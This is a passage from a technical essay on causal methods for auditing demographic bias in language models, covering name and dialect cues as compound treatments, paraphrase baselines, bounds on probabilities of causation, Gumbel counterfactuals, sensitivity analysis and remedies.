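If corrected self-consistency matched Causal Prompting, the corrected examples would explain the gain and the front-door weighting would be unnecessary. If uncorrected Causal Prompting kept most of the gain, the two rounds and the weighting would explain it. Existing comparisons do not settle this, because Zhang and colleagues matched the computation but not the corrected examples, and Li and colleagues' test with fixed token budgets included only causal methods.

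Even if the weighting clearly improved accuracy, that would not show that prompt and answer are confounded. If a random generator happened to produce the same questions and demonstrations, nothing would confound the prompts with the answers, but the software would do the same computation and be just as accurate.

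## What a change of name, dialect or stated group isolates

An auditor who chooses the prompt removes any confounding between prompt and answer, but still has to work out what differs between the prompts. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" changes the race that the name suggests, but also the social class it suggests, how familiar it is and which tokens the model reads. Even if the auditor assigns the names at random, the gap in the answers is the combined effect of all these changes, and the auditor cannot attribute it to any one of them. Epidemiologists call such an intervention a compound treatment.

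Suppose that two models score job applications. One gives 10 extra points to White applicants, and the other gives 10 extra points to applicants who seem to come from high-status families:

| What the name suggests | Model that responds to race | Model that responds to status |
|---|---|---|
| White, high status | 70 | 70 |
| Black, low status | 60 | 60 |
| White, low status | 70 | 60 |
| Black, high status | 60 | 70 |

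If the White names in an audit all sound high-status and the Black names all sound low-status, the audit compares only the first two rows. The gap is then 10 points for both models, however many applications the audit covers. Status is part of what the auditor changed, and it is not a confounder here because it has no influence on which name the auditor picks.

The effect of race has a single value only if every way of conveying a person's race has the same effect, an assumption known as treatment variation irrelevance. Let Y(a, v) be the output when the prompt conveys group a through version v, such as a particular name. The assumption is that

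Y(a, v) = Y(a, v′)

for every group a and every pair of versions v and v′. The model that responds to race satisfies this. The model that responds to status does not, because it gives a Black applicant 60 points with one kind of name and 70 with another. Gemma 3 showed a small failure of the same kind in Young and Matthews's audit of pain assessments, where it responded differently to two White male names.

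### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the apparent effect of gender comes from rewording alone. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions about patients and swapped the words that indicated the patient's gender. The model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question and left gender alone, it changed in 14.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

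When Llama-3.1-8B had to say whether patients could manage their condition at home, its answer changed in 6% of cases if a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens and in 14% if it altered 60%. For their main tests, Yang and colleagues therefore calculate what share of the tokens the gender edit changed, then have another model paraphrase the original prompt until it has changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, they use the closest paraphrase that does not exceed that share.

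They applied this matched baseline to MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found models more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and style of writing. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the language more uncertain, or made it more colourful. Each edit was tested on three yes-or-no questions about care, with two Llama models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five came from colourful language in the smaller model, and because the measures overlap, they amount to effects on two questions. No gender edit had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing.

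Repeating an identical prompt sets a lower baseline than paraphrasing it. In the same data, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them more than paraphrasing did. Young and Matthews compared changes of identity only with repetition, so the new wording may account for part of the small excess they found.

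A result no larger than the baseline does not prove equal treatment. Paraphrasing a medical case can slightly alter its meaning, which raises the baseline that the gender edit must exceed, and MedPerturb has only 100 cases. In a reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a test with 70 high-stakes decisions, none of 14 demographic contrasts remained significant. Yet one raw effect was one unit of log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of a favourable decision to 73%. An effect that large should be tested on more scenarios.

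Similar rates of change can also hide a disparity. Suppose a gender swap changes 149 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, always to women's disadvantage, while paraphrasing changes 141, about half of them in each direction. The rates are nearly the same, but the gender swap produces a gap of 14.9 percentage points and paraphrasing produces almost none. Audits that subtract the changes in one direction from those in the other, as Gao and colleagues' hiring audit did, are less vulnerable to this problem. Random effects of wording tend to average out over thousands of pairs if the audit uses enough different names.

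### Small shifts in one direction

Yang and colleagues did find a gender effect in a task where they expected one. Two Qwen3 models read 4,472 biographies and had to say whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The outcome was the log-odds of "professor", meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse". For biography i, let dᵢ be +1 if the edit turned a man into a woman and −1 if it did the reverse, and let Δᵢ be the change in log-odds relative to the baseline. They fitted

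Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

and found that β was about −0.5. A shift of that size would lower a 50% chance of "professor" to 38%. Few biographies were that close to the boundary, however, since the log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20. For the larger model, swapping gender changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

Counting changed answers misses any shift that stays on one side of the decision boundary. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes". Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. For distributions P and Q with average M,

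JSD = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)].

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The shift in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of about 0.02, and a test over many prompts can detect a consistent difference of that size. In simulations where Yang and colleagues controlled the true effect, JSD reliably detected moderate effects, while the count of changed answers rarely did.

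Unlike the coefficient β, JSD has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a disparity against women from a mixture of shifts in both directions. Divergence measures like JSD also require the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which some companies do not release.

### Four ways to signal the same group

Paraphrasing tests whether an edit does more than any rewording would. It doesn't test whether two signals of the same group have the same effect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, examined this with 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone is breaking the law. They chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender, and added four kinds of cue:

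- a note with the user's first name, as if from the chatbot's memory;
- a similar note that states the user's race, gender or both;
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real member of the group;
- for race only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with it, then correlated these changes across questions. The changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same kind of cue, while those for users of the same race correlated at about 0.66 under different kinds of cue. Changes produced by names from different lists correlated at 0.99. Changes produced by dialect had the lowest correlation with those produced by other cues, at 0.49.

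A model can treat two groups unequally even when the correlation between their answers is 0.98. If it recommended exactly $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation would be 1. The shared format also raises the correlation, because a note from the chatbot's memory may change the answers for both groups in the same way, whatever name it contains.

Average outcomes, which are more informative about bias, usually differed little between Black and White users when the cue was a name or an earlier conversation, but often differed more when it was dialect or stated race. Tonneau and colleagues counted a reversal when two cues produced differences in opposite directions and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. They found at least one reversal in eight of the nine combinations of model and task for race, and in eight of nine for gender. An audit using a single cue would have given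 a different direction for the racial difference than the majority of cues 32.4% of the time.

The result that most cues give isn't necessarily right, and with so many prompts even a trivial difference can have a narrow confidence interval. The dialect comparison also has a different reference group, because it compares the translated question with the standard English original rather than with a dialect associated with White speakers. Still, no single number could summarise these results for each model's racial bias.

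To find out why the cues disagreed, Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race. Llama and GPT-5.2 recognised over 99% of the users whom a note described as Black, but only 14.5% and 9.7% respectively from dialect, and under 2% from earlier conversations. OLMo-2 never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialects than any other model's did. The simpler explanation is that it responded directly to the grammar and vocabulary, though it might have inferred race without reporting it. A text's reading level, which dialect lowers and earlier conversations raise, predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, while the guessed race predicted them in seven.

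The choice of cue also matters when models play a person. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models write self-descriptions as people from 15 groups. The descriptions were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" than when it stated the group.

### What a name conveys besides race

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, measured what people and models read into the names that their audit uses. The benchmark contains invented profiles for hiring, lending and emergency care. The profiles leave out age, location and anything else that might suggest a group, so the name is the only sign of race or gender. Ten volunteers rated each of the 30 names with no profile attached. They identified the intended race every time, but also gave these ratings:

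| | White names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen as foreign-born | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Familiarity (average rating) | 3.95 | 3.01 | 3.95 |
| Ease of pronunciation (average rating) | 4.60 | 4.89 | 4.74 |

The volunteers judged Black names to be lower-status in 56% of ratings and White names in none. Four language models also identified race perfectly, but the share of Black names they classified as lower-status ranged from 0% for a Qwen model to 93% for another. An auditor therefore can't assume that a set of names conveys the same combination of traits to every model, or that a panel of people can establish what the names convey to a model.

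In the audit, four models made 7,909 decisions. Morla and colleagues found that the groups' scores were in a more consistent order than chance would produce in four hiring tests, and White male names scored lowest in all four. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. White male names were also among the harder ones to pronounce. Removing everyone with the surname Schroeder, including the hardest name of all, left the direction of the difference unchanged in three of the four tests, which is weak evidence against pronunciation as the explanation. Morla and colleagues describe any disparity in the benchmark as a response to "the whole bundle a name carries".

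An earlier draft reported a substantial disparity because its baseline was mismatched. It divided the spread among six groups by the difference between two runs of the same prompt and got a ratio of roughly 2.4. But the average range of six random draws from a normal distribution is 2.25 times the average range of two, so a model that treats all six groups alike can produce a ratio close to the draft's. The baseline has to use the same number of draws as the comparison, just as a paraphrase has to change as many tokens as the edit it is compared with.

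Knowing what a model associates with a name does not show which of those associations affect its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models on elite and common Chilean surnames. When forced to guess status, seven models gave elite surnames a significantly higher probability of high status than common ones. The difference was 62 percentage points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But when the models scored otherwise identical applications, elite surnames made almost no difference to Gemini's scores, and no model showed a clear advantage for them. Across the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20, though eight models are too few to estimate this precisely. Surnames may have had little effect because the applications already stated the relevant evidence.

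### Correcting for unintended changes

Editing can introduce some parts of a compound treatment by accident. A language model that rewrites a text to change its tone, for example, may also correct the spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a correction for this in studies of reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. The method rewrites each text twice, once to change the attribute under study and once to change it back, then compares the two rewrites with each other and leaves out the original.

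In one test, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of beginning a film review with a vowel, which should not matter. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that changed the opening scored −5.6, so the vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points. But the rewrite had also removed the spelling mistakes. When a second rewrite restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect became zero.

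The same result follows from a simple formula. Let W be 1 if the attribute is present and T be 1 if the text has mistakes, let the score be aW + cT, and suppose that every rewrite sets T to 0. For an original with W = 1 and T = 1:

- original minus first rewrite: (a + c) − 0 = a + c;
- second rewrite minus first rewrite: a − 0 = a.

The method assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Dialect could easily violate the first assumption. Translating a question into African American Vernacular English might make it less formal, and translating it back might make it more formal, so the changes in formality would not cancel out. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models and a sentiment classifier, not on demographic audits.

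Double rewriting also cannot remove associations that belong to the cue itself. If "Lakisha" suggests a lower social status than "Emily", it will do so in the rewritten texts too.

### Whether race can be separated from the rest

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that no improvement in design, such as matching names for status and familiarity, could isolate the effect of race alone, because there is no such effect. In her view, slavery, segregation and unequal access to schools and jobs created racial categories, and these inequalities are part of what race is rather than separate variables correlated with skin colour or names.

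Her example is a high school diploma on two otherwise identical résumés. Because American schools are segregated and unequal, an employer may take the same diploma to mean different things for a Black applicant and a White one. Naming a particular school would not fix this, because a mostly White school, a mostly Black school and an integrated school each suggest something different about each applicant. Even if the researcher could remove every such association, only a bare physical sign or the sound of a name would be left. Disliking that would be like disliking freckles, which is unkind but not the wrong that discrimination law exists to address.

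Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend the argument to perception. Researchers often define the effect of perceived race as the average of

Y(D=b, X=x) − Y(D=w, X=x),

where D is the race that a decision-maker perceives and X covers everything else about the case. The formula treats D and X as separable. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. If perceiving someone's race changes how the push looks, the decision-maker does not perceive the same X in both cases.

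The argument affects whether an auditor should hold social status fixed. If low status is part of what people perceive when they perceive someone as Black, holding it fixed removes part of the effect of perceived race. An auditor might still want to do so, because they think a disparity between applicants of equal status is the unfair kind. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept such choices but insist that they rest on a theory of fair treatment, which researchers should state and defend. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that audits do provide evidence of discrimination, because their design reflects a widely shared judgement about which applicants deserve the same treatment.

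The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that an experiment can reveal the effects of a social category without isolating it. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, and the high value of originals is a social convention. But a researcher could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. Similarly, an audit gives an applicant the name they would plausibly have had as a member of another race. The name is useful because it reliably signals race outside the experiment, even though the experiment breaks that link.

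Weinberger accepts that manipulating signals works only when the list of signals is short. After the 2016 US presidential debates, researchers restaged one with a male actor repeating Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeating Donald Trump's. Many spectators disliked the male Clinton more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. A smile may look different on a man, so a fair test might require changing the smile too, and then almost everything else. A prompt that gives a name and a list of qualifications is much closer to a résumé than to a debate, but a translation into dialect is closer to the debate because it can alter every sentence. Weinberger also concedes that manipulating signals cannot separate race from class.

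The dispute is partly about what the law requires. Pearl supports his causal account of discrimination with an American court ruling, according to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019). The court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this question misdescribes discrimination. Weinberger answers that the law could not do without such tests, since a claim of racial discrimination is much weaker if the person would have been treated the same had they been of another race.

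For many practical purposes, the right quantity to measure is the combined effect of everything a name or dialect conveys. A job applicant called Lakisha cannot separate the racial associations of her name from the others, and if the name lowers her score, she is worse off whichever association is responsible. The combined effect also matters for someone who writes to OLMo-2 in African American Vernacular English. The model's output includes no guess that the user is Black, so on a strict definition its different answer may not be an effect of perceived race. But if the advice is worse, Black users bear most of the harm, and a rule against disparate impact could apply.

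Choosing a remedy requires knowing which trait the model penalises. One model in the table penalises Black applicants, and the other penalises anyone whose name suggests low status, including White applicants. Making the second model ignore race would not change its scores. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs names that suggest unusual combinations of race and status, or prompts that state an applicant's background separately from the name.

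## What outputs can and cannot reveal about a hidden mechanism

With enough prompts, an auditor could distinguish a model that penalises Black applicants from one that penalises low status. But prompting cannot distinguish two systems that work differently yet produce the same outputs for every possible prompt, and some questions about bias depend on how a system works.

Suppose a prompt has two versions, X=0 and X=1, and a system tosses a fair coin U each time it answers. The coin has no influence on the prompt, so nothing is confounded. One system reports the coin (Y=U). Another answers 1 if the coin and the prompt differ, and 0 if they match:

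| Coin U | Prompt X | Y=U | Y=(X differs from U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both systems answer 1 half the time, whichever prompt they receive. If the coin toss is held fixed, changing the prompt never changes the answer in the system where Y=U, but always changes it in the other. An auditor cannot observe this difference, because running the system again means tossing the coin again. With unlimited prompt edits, the auditor can therefore learn P(y | do(x)) for every prompt, but not what one particular answer would have been under a different prompt.

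If X is a person's group, both systems are counterfactually fair by Kusner and colleagues' definition, which compares probabilities. That may be all a regulator needs, since everyone has the same chance of a good outcome. It doesn't help a rejected applicant who wants to know whether another name would have changed the decision.

### Bounds on the share of changed answers

The two output rates still limit how often a change of prompt could change the answer. Let p be the rate of favourable answers with one name and q the rate with another. Let s be the unknown share of cases in which the answer would be favourable with both names. Then p − s of the cases are favourable only with one name and q − s only with the other, so the share of answers that change is

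F = (p − s) + (q − s) = p + q − 2s.

The share s cannot be larger than p or q, so F is at least |p − q|. It also cannot be negative, so F is at most p + q. Finally, the share of cases that are unfavourable with both names, 1 − p − q + s, cannot be negative, so F is at most 2 − p − q. Together,

|p − q| ≤ F ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

For the model trained on the hiring records, with rates of 0.62 and 0.38, F lies between 24% and 100%. At the lower end, a b name loses the applicant the job in 24% of cases and never wins it. At the upper end, a b name loses the applicant the job in 62% of cases and wins it in the other 38%.

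Comparing separate runs does not measure F, because answers vary between runs even when the name stays the same. Two independent answers to the same prompt with a w name would differ 47% of the time, while independent answers under the two names would differ 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²).

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) gives the bounds for each direction of change and shows that they cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that no one is denied the job because of a w name. If that holds, F is exactly 24%. The output rates are compatible with this assumption but cannot confirm it.

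The bounds also apply to lawsuits. Suppose the model rejects an application with a b name. The probability that it would have accepted the same application with a w name is the share of applications accepted only with the w name (between 0.24 and 0.62), divided by the rejection rate for b names (0.62). The probability is therefore between 39% and 100%, so the rates alone are not enough to show that the name more likely than not made the difference. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required one group's risk to be more than twice the other's. Without confounding, a ratio above two is enough to put the probability above one half, but in this example the ratio is only 1.63.

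The same approach works for outputs with more than two values. Shu and Li (2026) proved in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that a single formula gives the tightest bounds for any number of prompts and answers.

### When the bounds are narrow

A range of 24% to 100% is too wide for most purposes. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows how to narrow such ranges in experiments on people. The method divides people by recorded features, calculates the bounds for each group and averages them.

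Suppose half of all job applications are strong and half are weak, with these acceptance rates:

| Applications | w name | b name | Share of answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.75 | 20–30% |
| Weak | 0.29 | 0.01 | 28–30% |
| All | 0.62 | 0.38 | 24–30% |

The overall rates are the same as before, but the upper bound has fallen from 100% to 30%. Grouping can also raise the lower bound. If a w name raised the chances of strong applications by 20 points and lowered the chances of weak ones by 20 points, the average effect would be zero, but at least 20% of answers would have to change.

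Kallus proves that the share of people harmed is identified only if, in almost every group, at least one option has a certain outcome. Data on people rarely meet this condition. An audit of a language model comes closer, because the auditor can repeat each prompt many times and treat every application as its own group. If the model almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the bounds on the share harmed are narrow. If it always does, the auditor can count the answers that change.

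*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how knowing part of the mechanism, in the form of an incomplete causal graph, can also narrow the bounds by ruling out some possibilities.

### Holding the random numbers fixed

Another approach is to specify how the randomness works, as Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues do in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. If the software adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the token with the highest total, it reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. One can then change the prompt or the model, keep the same random numbers, and see which token is picked.

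The random numbers used to generate an existing text may not have been recorded. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore draw new ones at random from those that would have produced each observed token, and reuse them to generate the alternative text.

For a single yes-or-no token in the hiring example, this method gives the lower bound, 24%. A different procedure gives the upper bound. It draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, then accepts a w applicant if the number is below 0.62 and a b applicant if it is above 0.62. The acceptance rates are still 0.62 and 0.38, but every decision depends on the name.

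That procedure is contrived, but more ordinary ones also disagree when there are three or more answers. Suppose a change of name has this effect:

| Answer | First name | Second name |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Refer to a person | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reject | 0.2 | 0.4 |

One common way to pick an answer is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one answer's probability, and choose the answer whose segment contains a random point. If the segments follow the order of the table, the same point leads to a different answer 40% of the time. Moving "reject" to the front lowers this share to 20%. With the Gumbel method, the share is 25% in any order.

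The Gumbel method avoids this arbitrary dependence on order by assuming counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, an intervention can change one answer to another only if it multiplies the new answer's probability by a larger factor than the original's. For yes-or-no answers, this is equivalent to monotonicity. Other methods also satisfy the assumption, so Ravfogel and colleagues add the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice. In this model, each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise then matches a language model's probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of Thurstone's model as an appeal to precedent, and outputs alone cannot test it. Someone who runs the software could look up how it samples and replay the same random numbers,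 but the result might differ on software that samples in another way.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. Of the alternative versions, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed as well. In one sentence where the location changed from Paris to Rome, the museum's founder also changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108.

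They also applied the edit to text unrelated to the Louvre. The original and alternative versions differed by about 10–15% in edit distance, which measures the changes needed to turn one text into the other. Other ways of changing a model had larger effects. A single changed token can alter everything after it, so a large difference in the text need not mean a large change in the model. Still, using the same random numbers for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because it removes differences that would appear between any two runs.

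### How strong a hidden variable would have to be

Other questions are about the world outside the model, such as whether employers responded to names or whether an applicant would have gone to a different school as a member of another group. An analyst cannot answer these by prompting the model, because a model trained only on names and outcomes is the same whatever produced the gap. To answer them, the analyst has to make assumptions about U.

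Sensitivity analysis replaces a single assumption with a range of them. In the hiring records, suppose that a hidden advantage raises an applicant's chance of a job by δ and is more common among w applicants by Δ. If the two effects simply add up,

observed gap = effect of the name + δ × Δ.

An advantage can explain the whole gap of 24 percentage points only if δ × Δ equals 0.24. If it raises the chance of a job by 40 points, it must be 60 points more common among w applicants than among b applicants, as it is in the first labour market. If it raises the chance by 30 points, it must be 80 points more common. If it raises the chance by less than 24 points, it could not explain the whole gap even if every w applicant had it and no b applicant did.

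Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace this kind of reasoning to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. They extend it to counterfactual fairness, where a hidden variable can affect several features of a person at once. One of their examples predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and their admission test scores, using data that also record race. The procedure has four steps:

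1. Fit a causal model in which race affects grades and test scores, grades affect test scores, and no hidden variable links the two.
2. Train a predictor on the parts of the grades and scores that this model does not explain. If the model is correct, the predictor is counterfactually fair.
3. Fit a second model in which the unexplained parts have a chosen correlation, as they would if a hidden variable affected both. Use it to work out what each student's grades and scores would have been had the student been of a different race.
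4. Give these altered records to the predictor. The average squared change in its predictions measures how unfair it would be if the second model were true.

Repeating the last two steps with stronger correlations shows how quickly the guarantee of fairness fails. On the law school data, unfairness rose at small correlations, grew slowly over a wide range and rose again near the maximum. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that errors in the model caused the early rise and that numerical problems caused the late one. A test with three linked features instead of two, on a 2014 survey of UK National Health Service staff, showed a similar pattern.

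At every correlation in both tests, the supposedly fair predictor scored as less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one of which did not use race. This comparison favours it, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors by how far their outputs were from the supposedly fair predictor's, not by changing anyone's race.

The law school example also covers only one kind of hidden variable, one that affects grades and test scores but not race. If every effect in the example were linear, such a variable would cause no unfairness by this measure, however strong it was, because ordinary regression would still recover the total effect of race on each feature. A hidden cause of both race and grades, such as birthplace in Rho and colleagues' graph, could cause more unfairness.

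### An omitted-variable bound for language models

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply similar reasoning to a model that encounters a new kind of text. Researchers usually predict its performance on the new text by giving more weight to familiar texts that resemble it. The prediction goes wrong if the two kinds of text differ in something the analysis leaves out, such as a fact about the writer or information in the text that is lost when software turns it into numbers.

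The error in the prediction is the average product of two mistakes, one in the expected loss (a measure of how badly the model does on a text) and one in the weight. This leads to the bound

|error| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The analyst can estimate two of these terms from the data:

- σ is the typical error when predicting the loss from the recorded features.
- ν measures how uneven the weights are. It is 1 if the two kinds of text look identical and grows as they diverge.

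The other three describe the omitted variables, so the analyst has to assume them:

- C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in the loss that the omitted variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight.
- ρ is the correlation between the two mistakes. If the omitted variables that affect the loss have nothing to do with how the texts differ, ρ is zero and so is the error.

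The paper defines ρ as a squared correlation and then squares it again in the bound, but the derivation requires the ordinary correlation.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, with σ = 0.4 and ν = 1.5. If C_Y² = 0.1, C_D² = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.042. If the predicted error rate is 20%, the true rate could then be as high as 24.2%, or 28.5% with ρ = 1.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael tested the bound on GPT-4.1, using competition mathematics problems and two altered versions of them. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic of the solution. The usual prediction was too optimistic for both, and more so for the problems with new logic. They then increased the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst case matched GPT-4.1's actual performance, which took much stronger omitted variables for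 the new logic than for the surface changes. This method is useful for diagnosis, but it requires the correct answers to the new problems, and anyone who has those can measure performance directly.

In other tests, they trained simple models to do well in the worst case that the bound allows. In one test, they generated labels for Amazon reviews from ten known features and then hid some of the features. The stronger the hidden features were, the more the method improved on the usual adjustment.

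In two tests with real labels, the true strength of the confounding was unknown. In the first, models learned to judge how positive a sentence is, and the hidden variable was probably the writer's intention. In the second, models learned to detect hate speech on Reddit and were tested on the social network Gab. Performance improved as the assumed strength ρ × C_Y × C_D rose, then declined. The best value was about 0.8 for the sentences and 0.06 for hate speech, so a value that suits one task can be far too high for another.

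All these tests concern average performance on new text, not gaps between groups. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael argue that the same reasoning applies to other tasks whose objective has a similar mathematical form, but an auditor would have to work out the terms for a disparity separately.

### Choosing the strength and checking it

The strength of U cannot be estimated from the data, so a person has to choose it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael leave the choice to whoever uses the bound. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest starting from an unacceptable level of unfairness, finding the weakest confounding that could produce it, and asking experts in the field whether confounding that strong is plausible. Publishing this threshold lets readers who disagree with the experts judge for themselves, which matters if the person doing the analysis works for the company under scrutiny.

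As a rough check, the analyst can leave out a recorded variable, measure how much the result changes, and ask whether U could plausibly matter more. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael did something similar by comparing a simple numerical description of each text with a richer one. In the hiring records, suppose that a university degree raises the chance of a job by 10 points and is 20 points more common among w applicants. Leaving it out would change the gap by 2 points, so a hidden advantage would need 12 times as much influence to explain the full 24-point gap.

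In the first labour market, an analyst who concluded that no such advantage exists would be wrong, because the advantage there is exactly that influential. The check is only as good as the argument that the hidden variable resembles the recorded ones. A bound is most convincing when the conclusion holds even for a U much stronger than any recorded variable.

### When the causal graph is uncertain

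Rho and colleagues search for hidden mechanisms that fit the data and calculate the effect of interest under each one, so nobody has to choose a strength. A hidden variable could in principle take any values, but they prove that a limited number is enough. With four recorded variables that each have two values, a hidden variable with 17 values can represent both the data and the effect. Their method repeatedly draws possible values of the hidden variables, functions and probabilities, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

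This method has been applied to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. The method attributed between 23.5 and 27.7 points to hidden common causes. For sex, the range was −12.8 to +15.2 points, so the method could not determine the direction of their contribution.

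The range for race is narrow because the graph, which Rho and colleagues learned partly from the data, contains no causal path from race to the score, either directly or through criminal records. Hidden common causes then have to account for the entire observed gap, and the range mostly reflects random variation in estimating that gap. If race did affect criminal records, as in the example Rho and colleagues use to introduce their method, part of the gap would be causal. The 95% range also depends on how likely each mechanism is assumed to be before the search. The range from the lowest to the highest result is closer to a worst case.

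Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, test counterfactual fairness with many different causal graphs. They resample the data many times and use an algorithm to find the graphs that fit each sample. The user can rule out implausible arrows, such as one from income to age.

In a test with artificial data, they measured how often a change of group turned a classifier's negative prediction into a positive one:

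| Restrictions on the graph | Average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 0–67.8% |
| Other features cannot affect the group | 59.5% | 50.3–71.2% |
| The group cannot affect one particular feature | 0.3% | 0–4.8% |

Every row used the same data and classifier. The last two ranges are fairly narrow but do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong. A narrow range can reflect a mistaken restriction just as easily as good evidence.

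Valério and colleagues also trained classifiers on the court records behind the COMPAS studies. For one classifier, changing a defendant's race from white to African-American turned 28.8% of predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, and both ends of the 95% range were also 28.8%. But the method assumes no hidden variables, so it attributes any correlation between race and criminal record that the other features do not explain to a causal arrow between them. Rho and colleagues allowed hidden common causes and found no causal path from race to the score. The two analyses use different outcomes and somewhat different features, so they do not contradict each other directly. Still, the zero-width range does not account for the possibility that a hidden confounder is responsible for the correlation.

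Kilbertus and colleagues keep the graph fixed and vary the hidden correlation. An analysis that allowed for uncertainty about both the graph and the hidden correlation would have worst-case bounds at least as wide as one that allowed for either alone.

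## Which disparities can be removed by changing prompts or by training on paired prompts

A developer who does not know which mechanism produces a disparity can still try to remove the input that triggers it. If a model penalises certain names on applications, deleting the names ends that penalty, whether the model was responding to race, social class or unfamiliar spelling. But the model can still respond to other parts of the application that carry the same information.

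In the hiring example, suppose that 90% of applicants with w names and 10% of those with b names list a certain hobby. The hobby is otherwise unrelated to the background advantage and to getting the job. The developer deletes the names and trains a new model on hobbies and outcomes. This model predicts 0.596 for applicants with the hobby and 0.404 for the others, so its predictions average 0.577 for w applicants and 0.423 for b applicants. The disparity shrinks from 24 percentage points to about 15.

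Other remedies block different routes:

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore the group | Nothing for certain, since the signal stays in the prompt | Any influence the model fails to suppress |
| Deleting the signal | Every effect of that signal | Proxies elsewhere in the prompt |
| Replacing a name with a set of similar names | Associations with that particular name | Whatever the names have in common |
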